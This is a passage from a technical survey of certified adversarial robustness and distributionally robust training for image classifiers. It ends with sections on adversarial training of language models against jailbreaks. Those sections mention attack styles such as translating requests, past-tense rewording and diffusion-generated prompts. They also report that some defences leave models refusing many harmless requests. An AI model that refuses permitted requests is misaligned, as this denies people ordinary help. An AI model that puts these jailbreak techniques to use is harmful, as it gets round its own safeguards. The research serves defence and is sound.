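A certified accuracy of 90% on the CIFAR-10 test set allows 1,000 errors among 10,000 images, and the adversary can choose which images those are. The set contains 1,000 aeroplanes, so the classifier could get every aeroplane wrong without violating the certificate. Kumar and colleagues say that they guarantee overall accuracy, not the stability of any one prediction. Their results for hue and single colour channels are exceptions, because in those cases the shift does not change any image's chance of being classified correctly.

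For order 1, the guarantee weakens as the group of images it covers shrinks. An adversary with an average budget of ε over the whole dataset can use all of it on a tenth of the images, such as the aeroplanes, and move them by 10ε on average. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, accuracy can fall by at most 4 points over the whole test set and at most 38 points on the aeroplanes. A single image can move by 10,000ε, a distance of 500, and the limit is then 100 points.

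## Certificates for individual predictions, and what they imply for distributions

The guarantee for a single image is a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the classifier's prediction. If the prediction is correct, the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error. If the correct label is unknown, the radius guarantees only that the prediction will stay the same within that distance. For example, a classifier that labels every image as a cat has an infinite certified radius for every image, including those it gets wrong.

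### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, which they call the base classifier, and build a new one from it. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer is then the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

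radius = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

With only two labels, the proof bounds how far p_A can fall when the image moves by δ. Among base classifiers with p_A = 0.9 at the original image, the worst case has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. After the move, its probability of giving the top label is Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), which is 0.75 for a move of 0.3 and falls to ½ at 0.64. The radius of 0.64 is therefore valid for any network with p_A = 0.9, and no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. The total variation limit from the previous section gives a smaller radius, 0.52.

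Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues guess the top label from 100 noisy copies of the image, then use another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit for p_A. They set p_B to one minus that limit, and abstain if the limit is ½ or less. Each image has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a radius that is too large, so about ten certificates in a test set of 10,000 could be false. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the top label, the radius in the example falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. But even if all the copies agree, the certified radius is at most 3.8σ.

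The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. A tiny perturbation might still change the base network's prediction, so users have to classify many noisy copies of every image. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while predicting its label from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving an image close to the edge of its certified radius, where two labels may be almost equally likely.

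The theorem holds however the base classifier was trained, but the certified radii are small unless the base classifier labels noisy images correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise. Later methods train on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier or maximise the certified radius directly.

Another approach is to put a denoiser in front of a network trained on clean images. The theorem still applies, with the denoiser and the network together as the base classifier. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, make good denoisers, but their noise estimates are imperfect, so the denoised images differ from those the network was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses a PGD-like search to find noise that leads to misclassification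 after denoising, and trains the network on the resulting images. This adversarial training makes the certified radii larger, though their validity depends only on the smoothing.

### Carrying intervals through a network

Bound propagation certifies the network itself, without sampling. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

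Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, x). Let the margin, the correct label's score minus the wrong label's, be h₁ − h₂. At x = 1 the margin is 1. If the adversary can move x by 0.2, the intervals are:

- x lies between 0.8 and 1.2
- h₁ lies between 1.6 and 2.4
- h₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2
- the margin is at least 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

The margin stays positive, so no allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. Two-class cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so the worst-case loss is at most log(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.51.

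The true worst-case loss is 0.37, because the margin here equals x and never falls below 0.8. IBP combines the lowest value of h₁ with the highest value of h₂, though no single input produces both. For a perturbation limit of ε, IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 3ε, so IBP can certify radii only up to 1/3, while the nearest error is at distance 1. In deep networks this looseness can build up from layer to layer.

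A complete verifier can remove the looseness by branch and bound. When a ReLU might be either on or off, the verifier splits the problem into those two cases and bounds each. The number of cases can double with every such neuron, so verifiers need a time limit. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows 600 seconds per image.

Bound propagation can also provide the training loss. The average IBP loss over the training set is an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the W∞ ball around that set, so minimising it lowers a valid bound on the pointwise robust objective. PGD training minimises an estimate that can fall below the worst-case loss, because its search can miss the maximum. In the example, a search that stopped at x = 0.9 would give a loss of 0.34, while the true maximum is 0.37.

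### Why tighter bounds can be harder to train with

Minimising a tighter upper bound does not always lead to more certified images. Linear relaxations bound each neuron by straight lines instead of constants, which keeps track of how neurons vary together. In the two-neuron example they give the exact margin. But in CIFAR-10 results that De Palma collected, CROWN-IBP, which uses linear bounds, certified 54.0% of images at a maximum pixel change of 2/255, compared with 56.2% for plain IBP. At 8/255 it certified 32.6%, compared with 35.0%.

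*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to discontinuity. A common rule for bounding max(0, z) from below uses the line z if the range of z extends further above zero than below, and the line 0 otherwise. If a small weight change moves the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the rule switches lines, and the lower bound at z = −1 jumps from 0 to −1. The IBP interval changes only from [0, 0.99] to [0, 1.01]. Gradient descent works much better when bounds change smoothly than when they jump.

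IBP training also tightens the network's intervals. In the example, a single neuron max(0, x) would give the same margin without any subtraction, and its interval would be exact. Minimising the IBP loss favours such networks, but it also discourages useful functions that depend on neurons cancelling each other, which probably explains part of the loss in clean accuracy.

De Palma's table contains an exception to the claim by Melis and colleagues that tighter relaxations consistently perform worse. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the tighter CROWN-IBP certified 22.1% of images at 1/255, and IBP certified 19.8%.

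More recent methods mix the two kinds of loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − w) · PGD loss + w · IBP loss.

De Palma used w = 0.004 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and w = 0.5 at 8/255. The mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it is not a certificate. The guarantee comes from running a verifier after training. Branch and bound can often certify an image even when plain interval bounds are too loose.

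CC-Dist (De Palma) and AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) both add a teacher, a PGD-trained network with the same architecture as the new network. CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT trains it to make predictions on attacked images that match the teacher's predictions on clean ones.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Accuracies in the table are in percent, and each radius is the largest change allowed to any pixel. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. De Palma's teachers have the same architecture but were trained with PGD alone.

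| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.6 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| | CC-Dist | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| | SortNet (earlier work) | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |
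| ImageNet64, 1/255 | PGD-trained teacher | 40.3 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| | CC-Dist | 28.2 | 17.9 | 14.0 |

(The teachers' certified accuracies are for the first 500 test images only.)

Compared with PGD training, CC-Dist lowers clean accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 23 points at 8/255 and 12 points on ImageNet64. In Mądry and colleagues' 2017 experiments, switching from ordinary to PGD training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but at 8/255 making a network certifiable seems to reduce clean accuracy far more than adversarial training does.

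In return, the true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. For AD-CERT at 8/255, it lies between 35.8% and 36.7%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from about 0% to 41.6%. The teacher may well be the more robust network, but the verifier cannot prove it in the time allowed. The best network on RobustBench has 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius, far above the best certified accuracy in the table, 40.4%.

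SortNet gets that result with an architecture whose scores can change by no more than the largest change to any pixel. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at a perturbation size of 8/255.

The same idea works well for Euclidean distance. If the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance, the certified radius is the margin divided by K, and computing it takes a single pass through the network (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). The difficulty is the loose product of stretching factors described in the previous section. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this product by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, and other layers that never increase them. Its networks, which have one to two billion parameters, improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a Euclidean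 radius of 1. However, *LiST* (2026) notes that this rigid constraint often prevents networks from producing the large margins that certification needs.

Cohen and colleagues used smoothing in 2019 to certify 49% of ImageNet photographs at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%, and 37% at a radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. Hedayatnia and colleagues reported new best results for smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2025. Noise still reduces clean accuracy considerably. The classifier in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) was 88.6% accurate on its own, but its smoothed versions reached 70%, 60% and 48% at three noise levels.

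These Euclidean radii are not comparable with those in the table. A full-size ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by 0.33/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.5.

### From single radii to a Wasserstein ball

Certified radii also give a guarantee against a distributional adversary. To cause an error on an image, the adversary must move the image's mass at least as far as its certified radius. Replacing the unknown distances to error with certified radii in the knapsack calculation therefore never underestimates the adversary, and gives a certified upper bound on the error for any order p. Images that are misclassified or have no certificate get a radius of zero.

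The four points from earlier lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from the nearest error, with ε = 0.25. Suppose a certification method proves radii of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 for them.

| Distance to error | Certified radius | Mass moved, p = ∞ | Mass moved, p = 2 | Mass moved, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
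| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.1% | 15.6% |
| Certified bound on error | | 50% | 78.1% | 90.6% |
| True worst-case error | | 50% | 70% | 80% |

For p = 2, moving the first three points uses 0.0425 of the 0.0625 budget. Moving the last point would take 0.16, so the remaining 0.02 is enough to move an eighth of its mass. The bound for p = ∞ is exact because each certified radius is on the same side of 0.25 as the true distance. For finite p, every underestimated distance leaves the adversary with more budget for the other points.

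Smoothing gives each image its own radius, as this calculation requires. A verifier usually tests a single radius s, so each image has a certified radius of either s or zero. If A is the certified accuracy at s, the knapsack bound becomes

error ≤ 1 − A + (ε/s)ᵖ.

AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of A = 65.1% at radius s = 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Against an order-2 adversary with ε = 0.5/255, the error is at most 34.9% + 6.25%, or about 41%. The bound rises to about 60% at ε = 1/255 and exceeds 100% at ε = 2/255, where the order-∞ bound is still 34.9%. Certifying the images at several radii would tighten the bounds for finite p.

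This bound is valid at every ε, unlike the first-order accuracy estimate of Bai and colleagues. It covers every distribution within ε of the test set, measured in the norm used for the radii. With smoothing, it also depends on the statistical confidence in those radii.

### What DRO and constrained learning still need

Neither DRO training nor constrained learning certifies single predictions by itself, because both work with average losses.

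DRO comes closer, because its robust surrogate can be evaluated on a single image. For squared Euclidean cost and any perturbation of length at most ε, weak duality gives

loss after the perturbation ≤ φγ + γε².

A wrong prediction has a loss of at least log 2, so if φγ is below log 2, the image has a certified radius of

√( (log 2 − φγ) / γ ).

With γ = 0.37 and φγ = 0.2, the radius is 1.15. A certificate also requires a proved upper bound on φγ, as the average-loss certificates do, but for each image separately.

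Constrained learning needs a larger addition because it has no counterpart to φγ that bounds the worst-case loss on an image from above. Robey's thesis treats constrained learning and verification separately. Its constrained-learning experiments report accuracy under attack, and a later chapter develops a verifier. One could combine the two by minimising the IBP loss subject to a limit on clean risk. The objective would then be an upper bound on the robust risk over the training set, and the dual variable ν would set the balance between clean and certified performance during training. Individual images would still need their own certificates.

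The alternative is to certify the network after training. A verifier alone certifies few predictions for most networks trained only on attacks. For De Palma's teacher networks, it certified at most 1.2% of images on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet64, though it reached 17.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Smoothing works with a network of any size, but the network must be trained to classify noisy images or have a denoiser in front of it.

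## Sampling error and sets that also reweight the data

Training and certification both use a finite sample, but an attacker will alter inputs outside that sample. A model can have a low worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball around its training examples and a much higher one around P₀, the distribution that produced them. Staib and Jegelka guard against this by enlarging the ball by the distance between the sample and P₀. The practicality of this approach depends on how quickly that distance shrinks as the sample grows.

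### How large the ball has to be

Covering a region in d dimensions takes about r^(−d) balls of radius r. With n examples, a typical new point is therefore about n^(−1/d) from the nearest one, and every coupling of P₀ with the sample must move mass at least that far on average. The survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes this rate as essentially optimal for the radius of a Wasserstein ball that must contain P₀. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as many examples. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary in only about 26 independent directions. Even in 26 dimensions, halving the radius would take about 67 million times as many images.

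The survey adds that the ball does not have to contain P₀, as long as the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the true expected loss for every model that training might return. Suppose the loss is a·z, where a has length 1 and z has d = 3,072 independent standard Gaussian features, and there are n = 50,000 examples. An adversary with radius ε raises the average loss by exactly ε. For one fixed a, a radius of 0.0074 makes up for the sampling error with 95% confidence. To do so for every a at once, the radius must be at least the length of the sample mean, about √(d/n) = 0.25. A ball containing P₀ would need a radius of about 75, because that is the typical distance from a new point to its nearest example.

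Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved a general result of this kind for orders from 1 to 2. Under conditions on the loss and the data distribution, a radius proportional to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to ensure with high probability that

expected loss ≤ worst-case loss around the sample + a remainder of order 1/n

for all models at once. The gradient penalty that approximates the worst-case loss at small radii therefore also limits the gap between training and test loss. For order 2, Gao's link to this penalty requires gradients that change at a bounded rate, which excludes ReLU networks.

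*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removed the remainder for general classes of models, but its proof needed differentiable losses and some restrictive technical conditions. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) dropped these requirements and covered ReLU networks. It assumes that inputs and parameters lie in closed, bounded sets, that the loss is continuous, and that no model has the same loss on all the data. If n is large enough and the transport budget exceeds α/√n, for a certain constant α, the worst-case loss is at least the expected loss with high probability.

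This rate is slower than it looks, because the budget is in units of transport cost. If the cost is squared distance, the W₂ radius is the square root of the budget and shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. The constant is a bigger obstacle, because it is at least 48 times the largest loss times a complexity term that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. The theorem also involves a critical budget, above which the adversary can push some model's loss to its maximum everywhere. If the critical budget and the largest loss are both 1, and the complexity term is 1,000 (the square root of a million parameters), the theorem needs more than 37 billion examples. The result is important for its rate, but it gives no usable radius for an image classifier.

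### Central limit theorems for adversarial risk

The bounds above limit the size of the sampling error, while a central limit theorem describes how the error varies from one large sample to another. In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved two such theorems for R, the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve. Their loss is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. The adversary's perturbations have no fixed limit but are penalised by a transport cost such as (distance/ε)ᵖ, with p > 1.

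In the first theorem, √n times the difference between R for the sample and its average over samples approaches a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². σ² comes from the solution of the dual transport problem, which assigns a number to each labelled input. If σ = 0.4 and n = 10,000, R for the sample is within 0.008 of its average about 95% of the time. But that average is generally below the true R, as with the transport bounds computed from samples. The theorem does not give the size of this gap, so even a narrow interval could exclude the true R.

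The second theorem removes this bias by adding smooth random noise, such as Gaussian noise, to the inputs. The value for the noisy sample then varies around the true value for noisy data, with an error that again shrinks like 1/√n. With an estimate of σ, one can build a confidence interval for the lowest achievable risk on noisy data. If a trained network's risk on the same noisy data, against the same adversary, were clearly above this interval, some of its risk would be avoidable. The interval does not bound the risk of any particular network, and finding it requires solving a transport problem that is hard for images.

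Both theorems require a unique dual solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes that have densities on connected regions, provided the best attack does not merge the classes completely. They also show why the theorems exclude a pointwise adversary. For example, suppose three equally likely classes lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each by up to 1, measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. It can bring all three to the origin, so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third class moves even slightly left, the adversary can merge only the first two, and the lowest risk drops to 1/3. A tiny sampling error can therefore change the result substantially.

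The slow rate appears again in Kim and Kwon's bound on the excess risk of the classifier that is best for the sample. In three or more dimensions, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d) because they allow any measurable classifier, whereas the 1/√n results restrict the learner to a family of limited complexity.

### Robust overfitting

Neural networks are in principle a limited family of functions, but they can still fit attacked training images far better than attacked test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that past a certain point, more adversarial training lowers the robust loss on training images but raises it on test images. On CIFAR-10, this point came shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate was first cut.

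| Dataset and largest pixel change | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to find them, but this selection alone could hardly explain an eight-point increase. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off.

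This finding undermined many comparisons between training methods. On CIFAR-10, PGD training stopped at its best point had a robust error of 43.2%, close to the published 43.4% for TRADES. TRADES had also benefited from early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none alone did significantly better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled data did better at some checkpoints, but the results varied widely between epochs.

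The cause of robust overfitting is still uncertain. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to memorising one-hot labels. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that robust test accuracy falls further as ε grows, as its theory predicts. Both accounts are compatible with the simpler observation that if the training radius equals the attacker's radius, the attack uses all of it and leaves no allowance for the difference between the sample and P₀.

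### Separate budgets and a second dataset

Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, account for sampling error separately from the attack on the inputs. The adversary first moves every training input by at most ε and then moves the resulting distribution by at most s in W₁ distance. This is tractable for logistic regression because the attacked loss has an exact formula that is convex in the weights and has a bounded slope. If labels cannot change, inputs are unbounded and both moves use the same norm, the second step adds s‖w‖∗ to the average attacked loss, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights. In their version, the adversary can also change labels, and label changes count towards the W₁ distance.

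A large s makes the model too cautious. Selvi and colleagues therefore use a second dataset, which might be synthetic or come from another region or period. They draw a second ball around this dataset, with a radius large enough to cover its own sampling error and the distance between the two sources. If both balls contain P₀, so does their intersection, which can be much smaller than either.

Suppose the loss is the value of one feature. The main sample has an average of 0.1 and its ball has a radius of 0.3, so the worst-case loss over that ball is 0.4. The second dataset has an average of −0.1 and its ball has a radius of 0.25, of which 0.05 is for sampling error and 0.2 is for the difference between the sources. No distribution in the second ball has an average above 0.15, so the worst-case loss over the intersection of the two balls is at most 0.15.

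Selvi and colleagues prove that optimising over the intersection is NP-hard for the logistic loss, even without attacks, so they solve a convex relaxation instead. Their method outperformed the benchmark approaches on standard datasets. But they mostly choose the radii by cross-validation, which does not guarantee that the intersection contains P₀. If the user underestimates the distance between the sources, the second ball may exclude P₀.

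### Reweighting existing examples

Sampling can also get proportions wrong. Suppose 10% of the images in P₀ show night scenes, but only 5% of the training images do. A Wasserstein adversary can correct this only by turning day scenes into night scenes, which means moving them a long way. An adversary that can reweight the data only has to roughly double the weight of the night scenes.

An f-divergence measures this kind of change. Let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0, and let w be the ratio of the density of Q to that of P. Then

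D_f(Q ‖ P) = E_P[ f(w) ].

Choosing f(w) = w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the χ²-divergence. On a training sample, w gives each example a non-negative weight, and the weights average 1. An adversary limited by such a divergence can therefore reweight the examples but cannot create an altered image.

Training against such an adversary might seem to prepare a classifier for a change in conditions. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that it can simply return the ordinary classifier. With the zero-one loss, every error counts the same, so the adversary's best strategy is to raise the weight of all the errors equally and lower the weight of everything else. For a χ² limit of b and an ordinary error of e, the worst-case error is

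e + √( b·e(1 − e) ),

or 100% once the limit is large enough to remove all the weight from correct predictions. With b = 0.1, an ordinary error of 10% becomes 19.5%, and one of 20% becomes 32.6%. Both classifiers look worse, but their order is the same. Hu and colleagues prove that the order never reverses for any f-divergence, although classifiers can tie at 100%.

Their other theorems cover the losses used in training. If the learner can choose any function and knows P₀, cross-entropy and several similar losses have a robust solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. With a finite sample and a real-valued output, as in two-class problems, every stationary point of the reweighted objective is also a stationary point of ordinary training with some steeper loss. A steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers, so reweighting may make the classifier worse without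 making it robust to a change in conditions.

Despite these theorems, reweighting may still change the result when the model cannot represent the best classifier, because giving the hardest examples more weight can lead training to a different compromise. In regression, training and testing can use the same loss, so reweighting can give real robustness. For classification, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting the adversary to shifts with a known structure.

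The zero-one argument also applies when a pointwise adversary moves the inputs first. Reweighting then raises every classifier's robust error without changing which classifier has the lowest error. Any benefit to the trained model must therefore come from the surrogate loss, the limits of the model or the effect on optimisation.

### Moving and reweighting together

*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) introduced a way to combine the two changes under a single budget. For a transport cost C, the divergence between Q and P is

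the least value, over distributions η, of D_f(η ‖ P) + C(η, Q).

The adversary reweights P to get η, then moves η to get Q. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a budget of b, the dual is

worst-case loss = min over γ > 0 of { γb + γ log E_P[ exp(φγ/γ) ] }.

The surrogate φγ is the same as in Wasserstein DRO, but an exponential average replaces the ordinary one. Suppose two examples have surrogate values of 0 and 1 at γ = 1. Their ordinary average is 0.5, and their exponential average is log((1 + e)/2) ≈ 0.62. Training on this objective gives the second example 73% of the weight. When γ is large, the weights are nearly equal.

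Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, proved that the lowest worst-case loss for the sample is close to that for P₀. For transport without reweighting, if the loss is between 0 and M, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than 2Dₙ + t is at most

exp( −2nt²/M² ).

Here Dₙ measures the complexity of the model class and, under suitable conditions, approaches zero as n grows. With M = 1 and 10,000 examples, t is 0.012 at 95% confidence. The version with reweighting applies only to classification and has extra terms, one of which accounts for the chance that a class is too rare in the sample.

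These results suit adversarial training because the radius stays fixed as n grows. They cover both hard limits on how far each input can move and softer penalties that allow an input to leave the ball, as in the framework of Bui and colleagues. Birrell and Shen also prove that the best model for the sample is nearly the best for P₀. But the theorems require a loss with a bounded slope in the input, and they apply to exact solutions of the min-max problem. Their bounds also contain a complexity term that may be large for deep networks, as do the finite-sample bound of Sinha and colleagues and the bounds for constrained learning.

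Liu and colleagues use a similar combination to reduce robust overfitting. Their adversary moves the sample by up to ε in Wasserstein distance, then reweights the result within a separate Kullback–Leibler budget r (γ in their notation). They also reverse the order of the two distributions in the divergence, so the final distribution can include inputs unlike anything in the sample. With r = 0.1, these inputs can have up to 9.5% of the mass. This is a sensible allowance for sampling error, since a finite sample always misses some kinds of image.

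Their theorem covers new data that a pointwise adversary perturbs by up to ε. For order 1, the expected loss on these data is at most the worst-case loss over the combined set with Wasserstein radius ε + σ, with probability at least

1 − e^(−rn) · (4/q)^m, where q = σ/(D + 1).

D is the diameter of the input space, and m is the number of balls of radius q needed to cover it. The bound holds for every model and does not depend on the number of parameters, but m grows exponentially with dimension. Liu and colleagues argue that the low intrinsic dimension of images keeps m manageable. Yet if images filled a 26-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, even a σ as large as 0.5 would make m = 2²⁶, or 67 million. With r = 0.1, the bound would be above zero only for samples of more than 1.9 billion images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the theorem does not certify the trained networks.

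In practice, they find altered images with Bui and colleagues' method, then weight the images in each batch to maximise the weighted average loss. When half the images in a batch have a high loss and half a low one, r = 0.1 allows the high-loss half up to 71% of the weight. The tests used a ResNet-18, 200 epochs of training and 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
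|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bui and colleagues | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined set | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 57.4% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Bui and colleagues | 56.2% | 29.4% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Combined set | 56.7% | 29.0% | 23.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the combined set cut the fall in robust accuracy from 7.8 points to 3.4, and from 6.8 points to 2.6 for a larger network. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, the ResNet-18 trained with the combined set had 44.1% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for PGD training. But the best checkpoint of PGD training was more robust than any checkpoint trained with the combined set on both datasets. PGD training would therefore do slightly better when validation images can be set aside for early stopping, and the combined set mainly helps when training has to run to the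 end. Raising r to 0.2 reduced overfitting further but lowered clean accuracy to 80.4%.

### Reweighting attacks on language models

Researchers have recently applied both reweighting and better coverage of the data to language models, where an attacker tries to get the model to answer a harmful request that it should refuse. The usual starting point is continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model and trains the model to refuse anyway. This takes much less computation than searching for harmful wordings.

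In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (May 2026), Zhang, Birrell and colleagues keep the attack but change how training averages the losses. Their method, WARDEN, uses the exponential average from the Kullback–Leibler dual, with the loss on each perturbed prompt in place of φγ, so prompts on which the attack does most damage get more weight. It adds a small constant to the dual multiplier for numerical stability. One version learns the multiplier along with the model, and another recomputes the best multiplier for every batch.

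The WARDEN experiments used four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table covers the version that recomputes the Lagrange multiplier. Attack success is the average over four types of attack on 40 harmful requests, and the last column gives the share of 40 simple, harmless requests that the model answered. The preference version of continuous training compares the harmful and safe responses with the original model's and uses no separate set of harmless conversations.

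| Model and base method | Attack success, without → with WARDEN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, continuous | 7.5% → 6.3% | 90% → 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, preference version | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, continuous | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B, preference version | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Llama2-7B, continuous | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
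| Llama2-7B, preference version | 0% → 0.1% | 85% → 97.5% |
| Llama3-8B, continuous | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

The preference version's result on Mistral is the most impressive, with attack success cut by more than half and little loss of usefulness. The gain on Zephyr was similar, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests. On Llama3-8B, the version with a learned multiplier reduced attack success to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests mostly changed by less than three points.

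With only 40 requests, the smaller differences in the table represent only a few successful attacks. Results also depended on the settings. For the preference version on Mistral, one fixed penalty gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. A Kullback–Leibler budget of about 0.1 worked best, and larger budgets weakened the defence, possibly because a few extreme prompts dominated training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks seen in training does not guarantee robustness to substantially different ones.

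### Sampling new prompts

Reweighting cannot help with a kind of prompt that is missing from the training set. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (February 2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that such gaps are why adversarially trained models still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a diffusion language model to generate many varied prompts that fit each harmful response in the training set. Training keeps the most effective prompts and applies continuous perturbations to them. A penalty keeps the trained model's answers to ordinary conversations close to its original ones.

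They tested two models on 100 harmful requests, using five kinds of attack. An attack based on a diffusion model was by far the strongest against earlier defences. The last column shows the XSTest score, which measures how often a model helps with harmless prompts that look dangerous. MixAT, an earlier method, combines continuous perturbations with changes to the text.

| Model | Training | Any attack succeeds | Diffusion attack succeeds | XSTest score |
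|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original model | 100% | 98% | 66.0% |
| | Continuous | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| | MixAT | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| | Distributional | 36% | 32% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 100% | 99% | 74.8% |
| | Continuous | 93% | 92% | 54.4% |
| | MixAT | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| | Distributional | 18% | 14% | 46.4% |

The new method had the lowest overall attack success on both models. Llama3-8B was at least as helpful after training with it as after continuous training, but Qwen2.5-14B scored 28 points lower on XSTest than the original model and about four points lower on two reasoning benchmarks.

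Nearly all the improvement over the other defences is on the diffusion attack. This attack uses the technique that generated the training prompts, so the test favours the new method. Continuous training already held the success rate of the other four attacks to 14% or less on both models. The results are good evidence that training on varied prompts protects against similar prompts, but weaker evidence that it protects against new kinds of attack.

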